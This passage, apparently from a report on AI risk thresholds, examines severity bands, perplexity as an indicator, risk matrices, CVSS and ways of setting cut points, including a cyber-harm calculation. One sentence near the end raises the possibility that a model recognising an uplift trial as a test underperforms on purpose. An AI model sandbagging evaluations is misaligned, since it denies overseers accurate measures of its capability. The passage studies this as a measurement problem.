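Even a good incident record would be hard to interpret once a scheme is in force. If a hospital rescues every patient who scores 7, those scores will look like false alarms. The Birmingham team largely avoided this problem because its hospital was recording NEWS2 while staff still responded to an older score. AI developers add safeguards to models they rate High, so a lack of harm from those models could mean that the safeguards worked or that the rating was too severe. Developers could learn more by recording the band that a proposed scale would give every model before the scale triggers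 any response.

The Basel calculation can be applied to AI tests without any data on catastrophes. A developer that runs 100 tasks can calculate how often a model with a given true success rate will land on the wrong side of a cut point, and publish these error rates with the scheme. The calculation covers only chance variation in test results, not the link between the test and harm. It also assumes, as Basel's does, that results are independent. Tasks that depend on the same skill tend to be solved or failed together, much as exceptions cluster in a market crisis, so 100 tasks may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

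Developers could also copy Basel's yellow zone. OpenAI already takes on the burden of proof by treating a model as over the threshold when the company can't show otherwise, but the Basel rules set in advance the range of results in which that burden applies, and they increase the penalty within that range. Some AI duties could increase in the same way, such as the amount of outside testing or the limits on how many staff can access a model. The decision to release a model can't be graded like this, so it has to depend on a single cut point.

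## Choosing what to measure and how many bands to use

The indicator to be divided into bands should rise with risk, keep distinguishing between models over the range that future models will cover, and mean the same thing at different companies. If it fails on any of these, placing the cut points carefully won't fix the bands.

An indicator can be easy to measure and still rank risks in the wrong order. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model refused 80.6% of test prompts about violence and extremism and 84.8% of prompts about sexual content, so violence looks like the bigger problem. The researchers then multiplied the share of prompts it did not refuse by how often such requests appear in real use, which was 0.79% for violence and 5.93% for sexual content. That gives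 about 15 unrefused requests per 10,000 for violence and 90 for sexual content, which reverses the order. (The paper prints 115 and 12 instead, which do not match its own inputs.) Neither ranking accounts for how much harm each answer could do.

The worked series measures the share of tasks solved, which can't exceed 100%, so there is little room for scores above model 7's. A developer can write harder tasks, but then the old cut points no longer apply. A developer also can't compare its score of 79 with another company's 79 unless both used the same tasks. Training compute has no ceiling and can be compared across companies, but it is a weaker guide to what a model can do.

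### Perplexity as a shared indicator

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers across the industry compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Their post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

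Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

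OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, measured on text from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the figures translate into the following average probabilities (geometric means) for the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
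| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues mainly that perplexity remains useful as models improve. The benchmarks that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while researchers have kept lowering perplexity throughout. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which compute does not. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a much better guide than compute. Developers can also measure perplexity on a *base model*, the product of the first and largest stage of training, before later training draws out the model's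 abilities.

#### Whether lower perplexity means higher risk

Perplexity misses a large part of recent progress. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that in OpenAI's own data, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the company's progress in that time came from reasoning and from training after the base model. Bands based on perplexity alone would probably have put those two models in the same band, so the proposal needs the other evaluations that OpenAI also plans to use.

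Perplexity is also of little use for predicting which abilities will appear. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that the abilities in the table would appear at those values, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. A cut point there would rest on an extrapolation that something important will appear. thezvi questions how much of the link between perplexity and mathematical ability is causal, since nearly everything about these models has improved over the same years.

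Another objection is that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves a version of this for compact models of the usual Transformer design. If such a model predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must be another text on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. This matters to someone choosing between models for a particular job, but it weakens OpenAI's proposal less because the proposal depends on averages over a large body of text.

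#### Whether it will stay informative

Perplexity has no fixed ceiling like a score out of 100, but it has a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have some loss, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence.

Bands of equal width would then cover very unequal amounts of progress. Suppose the floor for log-perplexity were 0.60. A step from 0.99 to 0.91 would close about a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor, while an equal step from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it. If the floor were 0.40, the second step would close less than a quarter. A developer that doesn't know the floor can't tell how much of the remaining distance a step closes.

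Small differences are also harder to measure. If important abilities appear only in the narrow range just above the floor, developers will need very large test sets to distinguish real gains from noise. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the company's published curve is an artefact of measurement.

#### Whether developers can compare their scores

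Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same phrase an overall probability of 1 in 64. One splits the phrase into three tokens, so its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The other splits it into six tokens, so its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The second model seems much better, although both predict the phrase equally well. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that one can lower a model's perplexity by changing only its vocabulary size.

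Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested reporting *bits per byte* instead. This measure divides a model's total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes, so the number of tokens doesn't affect the score. A probability of 1 in 64 is 6 bits, and the phrase takes 12 bytes in a standard encoding, so both models would score 0.5.

Even in the same unit, scores aren't comparable if developers test on different text, as Pachocki also cautions. Code is more predictable than a novel, and a test on one company's code favours models trained on similar code. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible when the tokens and text are the same. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman called this access a special case. An industry-wide limit would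 need a common test set that no developer could train on, and someone to keep it secret.

Pachocki's proposal also sets no first limit or date. Reuters, as cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), reported that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

For now, perplexity is better suited to triggering an investigation than to deciding a severity band. A fall in perplexity between one company's successive models, measured on the same text split into the same tokens, is good evidence that the base model has improved and needs new testing. Anthropic used a rise in effective compute in much the same way. But a small change in perplexity is poor evidence that a model is safe to release, because reasoning and later training could have made it much more dangerous.

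### How much information a band keeps

A single limit creates two bands. With more bands, a reader who sees only the label can better guess the underlying value, and statisticians have measured the improvement.

The British statistician David Cox (1957) asked how to condense a set of observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and made recommendations for a variable with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. His measure of lost information is proportional to the variance within the groups, as Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, explains. The share of information kept is therefore:

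$$\text{information kept}=1-\frac{\text{average variance within groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

The information that grouping keeps can be measured by replacing each observation with its group's average and calculating the share of the original variance that remains. If a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is split at 0, the upper half averages 0.80 and the lower half averages −0.80. Values of 0.1 and 2.5 both become 0.80, so the difference between them is lost. The new values have a variance of 0.80 squared, or 0.64, so two groups keep 64% of the information.

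The same calculation gives the figures for more groups, with the cut points placed optimally for each number of groups. The figures are higher for a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely.

| Groups | Kept, normal distribution | Gain from the extra group | Share of cases in each group (normal) | Kept, uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | – | 50%, 50% | 75% |
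| 3 | 81% | 17 points | 27%, 46%, 27% | 89% |
| 4 | 88% | 7 points | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 4 points | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 96% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few groups. Eubank shows that when there are already many groups, doubling their number cuts the loss to about a quarter. *Silence is golden, but my measures still see*, a study of outcome measures in medical trials, finds that three to five groups recover most of the variance.

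*Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that the best groups for a normally distributed variable are larger in the middle and smaller at the ends. These keep only slightly more information than groups of equal size, 81% compared with 79% when there are three groups.

#### Why more bands do not always keep more

These percentages assume well-placed cut points, and bad placement can cancel out the benefit of an extra band. The seven models in the worked series fall into three of the scheme's four bands. Replacing each score with its band's average keeps 76% of the variance. Two bands divided anywhere between 52 and 79 would keep 80%, because they would separate the five weaker models from the two strong ones, while the original scheme puts the scores 52 and 79 in the same band.

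The percentages also assume that the distribution stays the same. That is reasonable for adult height or blood pressure, but AI models improve every year. Suppose a developer divides today's models into the four bands that keep the most information for a normal distribution, and the distribution then moves up by two standard deviations. The same cut points would keep 45% of the information instead of 88%, and about 85% of models would be in the top band. To keep 88%, the developer would have to move the cut points as models improved, and the bands would no longer mean the same thing from year to year.

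This definition of information treats differences of the same size as equally important, wherever they fall on the scale. But a developer deciding whether to release a model cares mostly about which side of the release threshold the model falls on. If 70 is the right threshold, two bands divided there contain everything the decision needs, though they show little of the trend. A scheme could also keep 92% of the information and still lack a cut point where the decision changes.

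#### The cost to research

For research, the loss of information is a more direct problem. Mallett, Royston and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, warn that splitting a continuous variable in two is "equivalent to losing a third of the data". This is close to the 36% lost when a normally distributed variable is split into two groups. If an outcome rises steadily with the variable, a study that uses only the two halves needs about 1.6 times as many patients to detect the relationship as reliably as one that uses the exact values. Splitting also creates a large, artificial jump in estimated risk between nearly identical patients on either side of the line.

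Researchers often divide continuous variables into categories anyway. Of the 47 cancer studies that Mallett and colleagues examined, only one kept all its continuous variables continuous. Twenty-four categorized all of them, nine categorized some, and 13 did not clearly report what they did.

Two groups also can't show the shape of a relationship. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, notes that many statisticians prefer at least three groups because these can show that a trend is not a straight line. If researchers find more misuse incidents among models rated High than among those rated Low, they can't tell whether incidents rise steadily with capability or only above some level. A middle group would help them begin to distinguish the two patterns, and the original scores would help much more.

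#### Reasons to use few bands

In *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012) raise major concerns about dividing variables into categories for analysis, but accept that a two-way split may be necessary for later use in the clinic. The same approach would suit AI developers, who also have to act on their measurements. They could study risk with the original scores and use bands to trigger responses.

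There is also a statistical case for simple categories when outcomes are rare. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of coronary care, argues that a continuous model fitted to very few events can be unstable and may need assumptions that the data can't support. In that situation, a two-way split that doctors choose in advance on clinical grounds can be a sensible compromise. AI catastrophes are rarer still, which is a reason not to fit an elaborate curve to the outcomes, but a developer can still publish the score.

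*A comparison of methods to adjust for continuous covariates*, a study of clinical trials, warns that using too many groups in a small sample can reduce a study's power to detect an effect. In a risk scheme, each additional cut point also adds another place where chance can change the label.

The number of different responses is therefore a better guide to how many bands to use than the percentage of information kept. If a developer would do the same thing in two neighbouring bands, merging them doesn't change the response. OpenAI's decision to drop its Low and Medium levels is consistent with this.

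### Combining bands

Many schemes grade several things separately and then combine the grades. This is difficult because grades are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank cases without measuring how far apart they are. Critical is worse than High, but you can't tell from the labels whether it is twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

Someone has to turn grades into numbers before adding or multiplying them. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a review of statistical methods, points out that codes such as 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 4 imply a metric, meaning they set the distances between categories. Codes that keep the grades in the same order can still change which model ranks as more dangerous. Suppose one model is Moderate for both cyber attacks and biological weapons, while another is Low for cyber attacks and High for biological weapons. If Low, Moderate and High count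 as 1, 2 and 3, both models total 4. With 1, 2 and 4, the second model scores higher, by 5 to 4. With 1, 3 and 4, the first model scores higher, by 6 to 5.

#### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid that combines a band for how likely a harm is with a band for how severe it would be. Many companies and governments use them because they are easy to fill in and discuss. The matrix below is an invented example.

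| Probability | Loss under $10 million | $10 million to under $100 million | $100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to under 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

One hazard has a 9% chance of causing a $90 million loss, and another has a 50% chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss (probability times size of loss) is $8.1 million for the first and $5 million for the second. Yet the matrix rates the first Low and the second High. A manager who followed the ratings would spend money on the smaller risk.

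The first hazard lies near the top of both its bands and the second at the bottom of both, but the rating doesn't depend on where in a band a hazard lies. Better cut points can make such reversals rarer but can't eliminate them. Hazards with equal expected loss lie along a curve, because a lower probability can offset a larger loss, whereas the borders between ratings follow the straight edges of the cells. Near every border, some hazards on the lower-rated side therefore have a higher expected loss than some on the other side.

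*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (not the statistician of 1957), sets out these problems and shows that a matrix can do worse than chance when more frequent harms are less severe. In a two-by-two matrix of the kind he analyses, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A hazard is Low if both values are below 0.5, Medium if one is above, and High if both are. If the two values always add up to 0.75, a hazard with values of 0.375 and 0.375 is Low and has an expected loss (likelihood times severity) of 0.14. A hazard with values of 0.60 and 0.15 is Medium, but its expected loss is only 0.09. Every Low hazard in this example has a higher expected loss than every Medium one, so a coin toss would be a better guide than the matrix to which of the two is worse.

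AI risks may well follow this pattern, with frequent small frauds at one end and unlikely catastrophes at the other. A developer that graded both on one matrix could easily rank them in the wrong order.

People who defend matrices reply that organisations often lack the numbers to calculate risk directly. An organisation that knew a hazard had a 9% chance of causing a $90 million loss would not need a matrix, but it usually has only a rough judgement. A precise-looking calculation from invented numbers could mislead more than a coloured grid. A matrix also makes a group discuss likelihood and severity separately, and can sort obviously minor hazards from obviously major ones.

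This is a fair defence of using a matrix for a first sort. Louis Anthony Cox recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgements inside the matrix, but did not call for a ban. His conditions for a sound design include that every risk in the top rating should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The invented matrix fails that test. The defence is much weaker when an organisation uses a matrix to decide what to spend money on first, because matrices are least reliable at ordering similar risks. Publishing both coordinates along with the colour, as kidney doctors do, would reduce the harm.

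#### CVSS: from categories to a number and back

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades flaws in software. Security teams often use it to decide which flaws to fix first. Under version 3.1, which FIRST, an association of security response teams, published in 2019, an analyst chooses a category for each of eight features of a flaw. One is whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and another is whether the victim has to do something, such as open a file. Each category has a fixed weight. For a flaw that affects only the component it is in, the basic score is:

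$$6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr]+8.22\times V\times K\times P\times U$$

The first part measures damage from the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), each weighted 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The second part measures how easy the attack is, from the attacker's route (*V*), the attack's complexity (*K*), the access rights it needs (*P*) and whether it needs a victim's help (*U*). The system rounds the total up to one decimal place, caps it at 10 and sorts it into bands. Low ends at 3.9, Medium at 6.9, High at 8.9 and Critical at 10.

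A flaw in the worst category for every feature gets 5.87 for damage and 3.89 for ease of attack. These add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, or Critical. If the attack also needs a victim to open a file, the weight *U* falls from 0.85 to 0.62, the total drops to 8.8, and the flaw is rated High. A weight slightly larger than 0.62 would have kept it in Critical.

The decimal place in a CVSS score makes it look like a measurement, but the score comes entirely from categories and chosen weights. A score of 8 does not mean that a flaw is twice as harmful as one that scores 4. CVSS measures the severity of a flaw, not the risk to a particular organisation, which depends on whether the organisation uses the software and whether anyone is attacking it.

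The system's designers have a good answer to part of this criticism. Analysts publish the categories along with the score, so anyone can recalculate the score or ignore it and use the categories directly. Version 4.0, from 2023, also abandoned the formula. Its designers sorted the possible combinations into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them, and derived the scores from the resulting order. The score is therefore a fair summary of expert rankings, but it still does not measure how much more severe one combination is than another.

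NEWS2 also adds up ordinal points, but researchers can check its total against patient outcomes. If patients with higher totals die more often, the total is useful even though nobody has shown that three points are three times as bad as one. Developers who combine grades for AI risks have hardly any outcomes to check the combined grade against, so they depend much more on the reasoning behind the numbers.

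### Severity grades in AI safety tests

Tests of AI models have the same problems on a smaller scale. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) used three AI judges to grade how much harm six small models' answers to 200 patient questions could do. They graded each answer from 0 to 5 in six categories, such as dosage instructions and overconfident claims. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, while suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. An answer's overall grade is its highest in any category, because severity is "ordinal, not additive".

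That rule avoids adding grades across categories, but the study then averages them across the three judges and across questions, which also assumes equal steps between grades. A model that gives one catastrophic answer and four harmless ones averages 1, the same as a model with five answers at grade 1. The six models' averages ranged only from 1.24 to 1.43, which hid real differences. Two of the three medically trained models received lower grades than their general counterparts for mentions of high-risk drugs and higher grades for overconfident claims.

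Most AI safety benchmarks do not grade severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 166, or 79%, relied mainly or only on yes-or-no results, such as whether an attack succeeded. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Of those, 14 gave a principled justification for the levels, drawing on earlier research, industry standards or rules for acceptable use of AI. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. Yu and colleagues often found it unclear whether each step up in level represented an equal increase in harm.

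The survey covers published benchmarks rather than developers' own frameworks, so it doesn't show how well companies justify their bands. But a developer that builds an indicator from existing benchmarks will usually start from yes-or-no results, which put each task into one of two bands before anyone draws a cut point on the total. The worked series also uses yes-or-no results, so a model scores 79 whether it almost completed the other 21 attacks or never started them. Recording how many steps of each attack the model completed would preserve some of that difference.

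Yu and colleagues recommend calculating risk as severity times likelihood, as safety engineers do. This works if severity has a unit, such as deaths or dollars. If severity is only a grade from 1 to 5, the product depends on the arbitrary spacing between grades, which also makes risk matrices unreliable. OpenAI's definition of severe harm at least gives one point on such a scale a physical or financial meaning.

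## Setting the cut points

After choosing an indicator and the number of bands, a developer must decide where each band begins. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that experts agree developers should justify that decision but do not agree on how. A developer can start from the consequences of a mistake, past outcomes, estimates of harm, the speed of progress or expert judgement. These methods need different data and can put the same model in different bands.

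### The costs of a mistake

A response such as delaying a release is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Suppose a developer believes that a model is dangerous with probability *p*. A needless response costs *H*, and a needed one brings a net benefit of *B*. On average, responding gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*, so the developer should respond when:

$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

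The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this rule for doctors who must decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. If a needless delay costs $50 million (*H*) and a needed one brings a net benefit of $950 million (*B*), *B* is 19 times *H* and the cut point is 5%.

For catastrophic harms, the cut point is very low. If a delay costing $100 million would certainly prevent a $100 billion loss, the developer should delay whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. If the delay would prevent only half the loss, the cut point doubles to 0.2%. The cut point should therefore be higher for a less effective response, even when the danger is the same.

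Each response also needs its own cut point. Extra testing costs much less than a delay, so it is worthwhile at a lower probability. This is one reason to put an alert threshold below the main one.

To use the rule, a developer has to convert the probability into a test score. Suppose that, in the worked series, a score of 40 meant a 1% chance that the model was dangerous, 60 meant 5% and 75 meant 20%. With *B* at 19 times *H*, the cut point would be 60. It would be 40 if *B* were 99 times *H*, and 75 if *B* were only 4 times *H*. Nobody has a reliable curve relating scores to probabilities for AI, so a developer can use the rule to find the probability at the cut point but can't reliably convert it into a score.

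The best cut point also depends on whose costs are counted. A developer pays for a delay, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If only $150 million of the $950 million benefit reached the developer, the best cut point for the developer would be 25% instead of 5%.

### Past outcomes

With enough past cases, a developer could choose a cut point by checking how well each candidate separates dangerous models from safe ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that a cut point flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe models that it does not flag. Lowering the cut point raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of safe models flagged, for every possible cut point.

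The curve doesn't identify the best point on it. Many researchers choose the one with the highest *Youden's index*:

$$J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

An index of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the test does no better than chance. The Birmingham data on NEWS2, the hospital warning score, show how the index works.

| Cut point | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
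| 7 | 26.4% | 98.6% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 46.2% | 94.8% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 54.8% | 89.9% | 0.45 |

The index is highest at 4 among these three cut points. It gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which implies a strong assumption about how much worse a missed event is than a false alert, even though it seems neutral. The hospital recorded about 445 scores with no event in the next 24 hours for every score that preceded one. One percentage point of specificity therefore covers about 445 times as many scores as one point of sensitivity, so weighting them equally means accepting up to about 445 false alerts to catch one more event. Moving the cut point from 5 to 4 adds about 253 false alerts for each extra event caught, which is within that limit. A hospital willing to accept only 100 would stay at 5.

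Sensitivity cannot be calculated for any cut point because there are no AI catastrophes to use as labelled cases. A developer could instead use confirmed misuse incidents or expert panels' verdicts as labels, but it would then choose the cut point that best predicts minor incidents or experts' opinions.

Even with labels, choosing the cut point that best fits the data can give misleading results. In his 1991 letter, Altman criticised a breast cancer study that had tried every possible cut point for the share of tumour cells copying their DNA and kept those that best separated patients by outcome. This procedure always overestimates how well the measure predicts outcomes, because it selects a split that looks best partly by chance. It also makes a useless measure more likely to appear statistically significant. Research teams with different samples from the same population will find different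 "optimal" cut points, which makes their results hard to compare.

A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose 20 models have different scores, ten of them later cause an incident, and the scores are unrelated to which ten. Youden's index would average 0 with a cut point fixed in advance, but 0.23 if researchers try every cut point and report the best. The chance of an index of 0.4 or more, which would look like a useful test, is 21% with the best cut point and 9% with one fixed at the middle of the scores.

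Altman recommended choosing cut points before looking at the data. For AI developers, this means not moving a cut point after seeing which side of it a new model falls on. Researchers can divide cases into groups of equal size or with similar numbers of outcomes, or use familiar cut points so that others can compare results.

### Modelled harm

Without a record of outcomes, a developer can calculate how much harm a capability might cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a developer should first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work back to the capability. For example, it might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by more than a set amount. It would then model the steps from capability to harm and find the capability at which the risk passes that limit. This becomes the capability threshold,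 and the developer chooses safeguards that bring the risk back below the limit.

Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk that a plant will kill a given member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The two nuclear limits create three bands, each with a stated meaning.

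Setting the risk limit first makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its newest model poses is acceptable. The company can also adopt better safeguards without changing the limit. But AI risk estimates are unreliable, and a company with a launch planned has a reason to produce low ones. Setting a limit also requires weighing harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators more legitimate than companies for that decision. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis, and rely mainly on the thresholds until risk estimates improve.

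#### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put numbers into this method. They want minimum thresholds that outsiders could check at every company. For each kind of attack, they calculate a year's expected harm as:

$$\text{harm}=N\times P\times h$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the share that succeed, and *h* is the average damage from a success. They begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that total among ten kinds of attack. They then consider a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and estimate how many attempts it would add and how often these would succeed.

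For example, in a ransomware attack on a large company, criminals lock the company's files and demand payment. Without AI, there are 50,000 attempts and half succeed, at $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. The model adds 5,000 attempts, or 10% more, and 60% of these succeed, so it adds $12 billion. The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives these totals.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
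|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks using unknown flaws or suppliers, or on critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues estimate the added harm by assuming that anyone can use the model through a public service. For other kinds of release, they multiply this estimate by an exposure factor for each group of attackers. They double the estimate if the model's weights (the learned numbers it uses to produce output) are published, because users can then remove its safeguards.

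| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range for a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

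They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. To keep the totals below that figure, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes.

#### From harm to a test score

The total alone doesn't give a cut point for capability. A model that never completed the simulated network attack used in the calculation would still add $49.9 billion a year, because the estimates for phishing and other common crimes don't depend on that test. So under public access, every model the calculation covers is far above $1 billion.

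The part of the calculation that uses the test can produce a cut point. Ransomware and data theft at large companies account for 7,500 extra attempts at $4 million per success, so the added harm is $30 billion times the success rate. The cut point is a success rate of 3.3%, where this harm reaches $1 billion. It would be 1.7% with the highest baseline estimate and 17% with the lowest. If only vetted customers had access, this harm would stay under $0.3 billion even if every attempt succeeded, so there would be no cut point. A capability threshold derived from harm therefore has to specify who will have access to the model.

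Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler rule, under which a model triggers stronger safeguards once it completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack at least once within a budget of 100 million tokens. They argue that a company would find it easier to dispute a particular success rate, such as 5%, than the difference between no successes and some.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
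|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two rows best support a common floor. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Both models would have reached the proposed floor. However, the floor would also have hidden the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, since Opus 4.6 completed five more steps on average but didn't finish the attack.

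The floor depends heavily on test conditions. Models get further with more tokens, and researchers have found no point at which the gains stop, so the same model might fail with one budget and succeed with a larger one. To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but a single completion meets this requirement. The result therefore also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one completion in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

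#### How far to trust the numbers

Anterola and colleagues warn repeatedly that nearly all the inputs are their own prior estimates. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from common crimes is an assumption. The exposure factors have no published source. For attacks on large companies, they used the 60% success rate from the simulated network. They got 8.4% when they instead multiplied estimates for each stage of an attack, mostly from an earlier study of ransomware against smaller firms.

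They are confident in one conclusion, that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds across the whole range for the baseline. The calculation ignores the help AI gives defenders, but even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, $18.25 billion would remain.

Those checks change one assumption at a time. Combining the lowest baseline, full cancellation of common crimes and the 8.4% success rate would give an added harm of about $0.55 billion. That combination is extreme, but it shows that even the firmest conclusion depends on the priors. The method is more useful for deciding what to measure next, such as how often criminals get past customer identity checks, than for producing a final number.

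#### Why biology has no number

The same method did not produce a cut point for biological weapons. An attacker has to get through several stages, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each. If AI raises the chance at one stage from 50% to 100%, the overall chance doubles, but it is still at most 1% if another stage has a 1% chance. Current models help most with information, while several of the hardest stages depend on materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as AI design tools and automated laboratories improve. It may also be weaker than it looks because an attacker who fails at a stage may be able to try it another way.

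Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to correct their estimates against data. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check estimates of the number of attempts, their success rate or the harm per success. There is also no single test that covers the whole process of such an attack, still distinguishes between the strongest models and has outside validation.

The closest substitute is Anthropic's uplift trials, which compare how well people plan with and without a model's help. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's cut point of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company published no error margins, so these differences could be due to chance. A model that recognises the trial as a test might also perform below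 its real ability.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, but Anthropic found its own too vague to apply with confidence. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" give the significant help described in its higher threshold, if that threshold is read literally. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the higher threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind.

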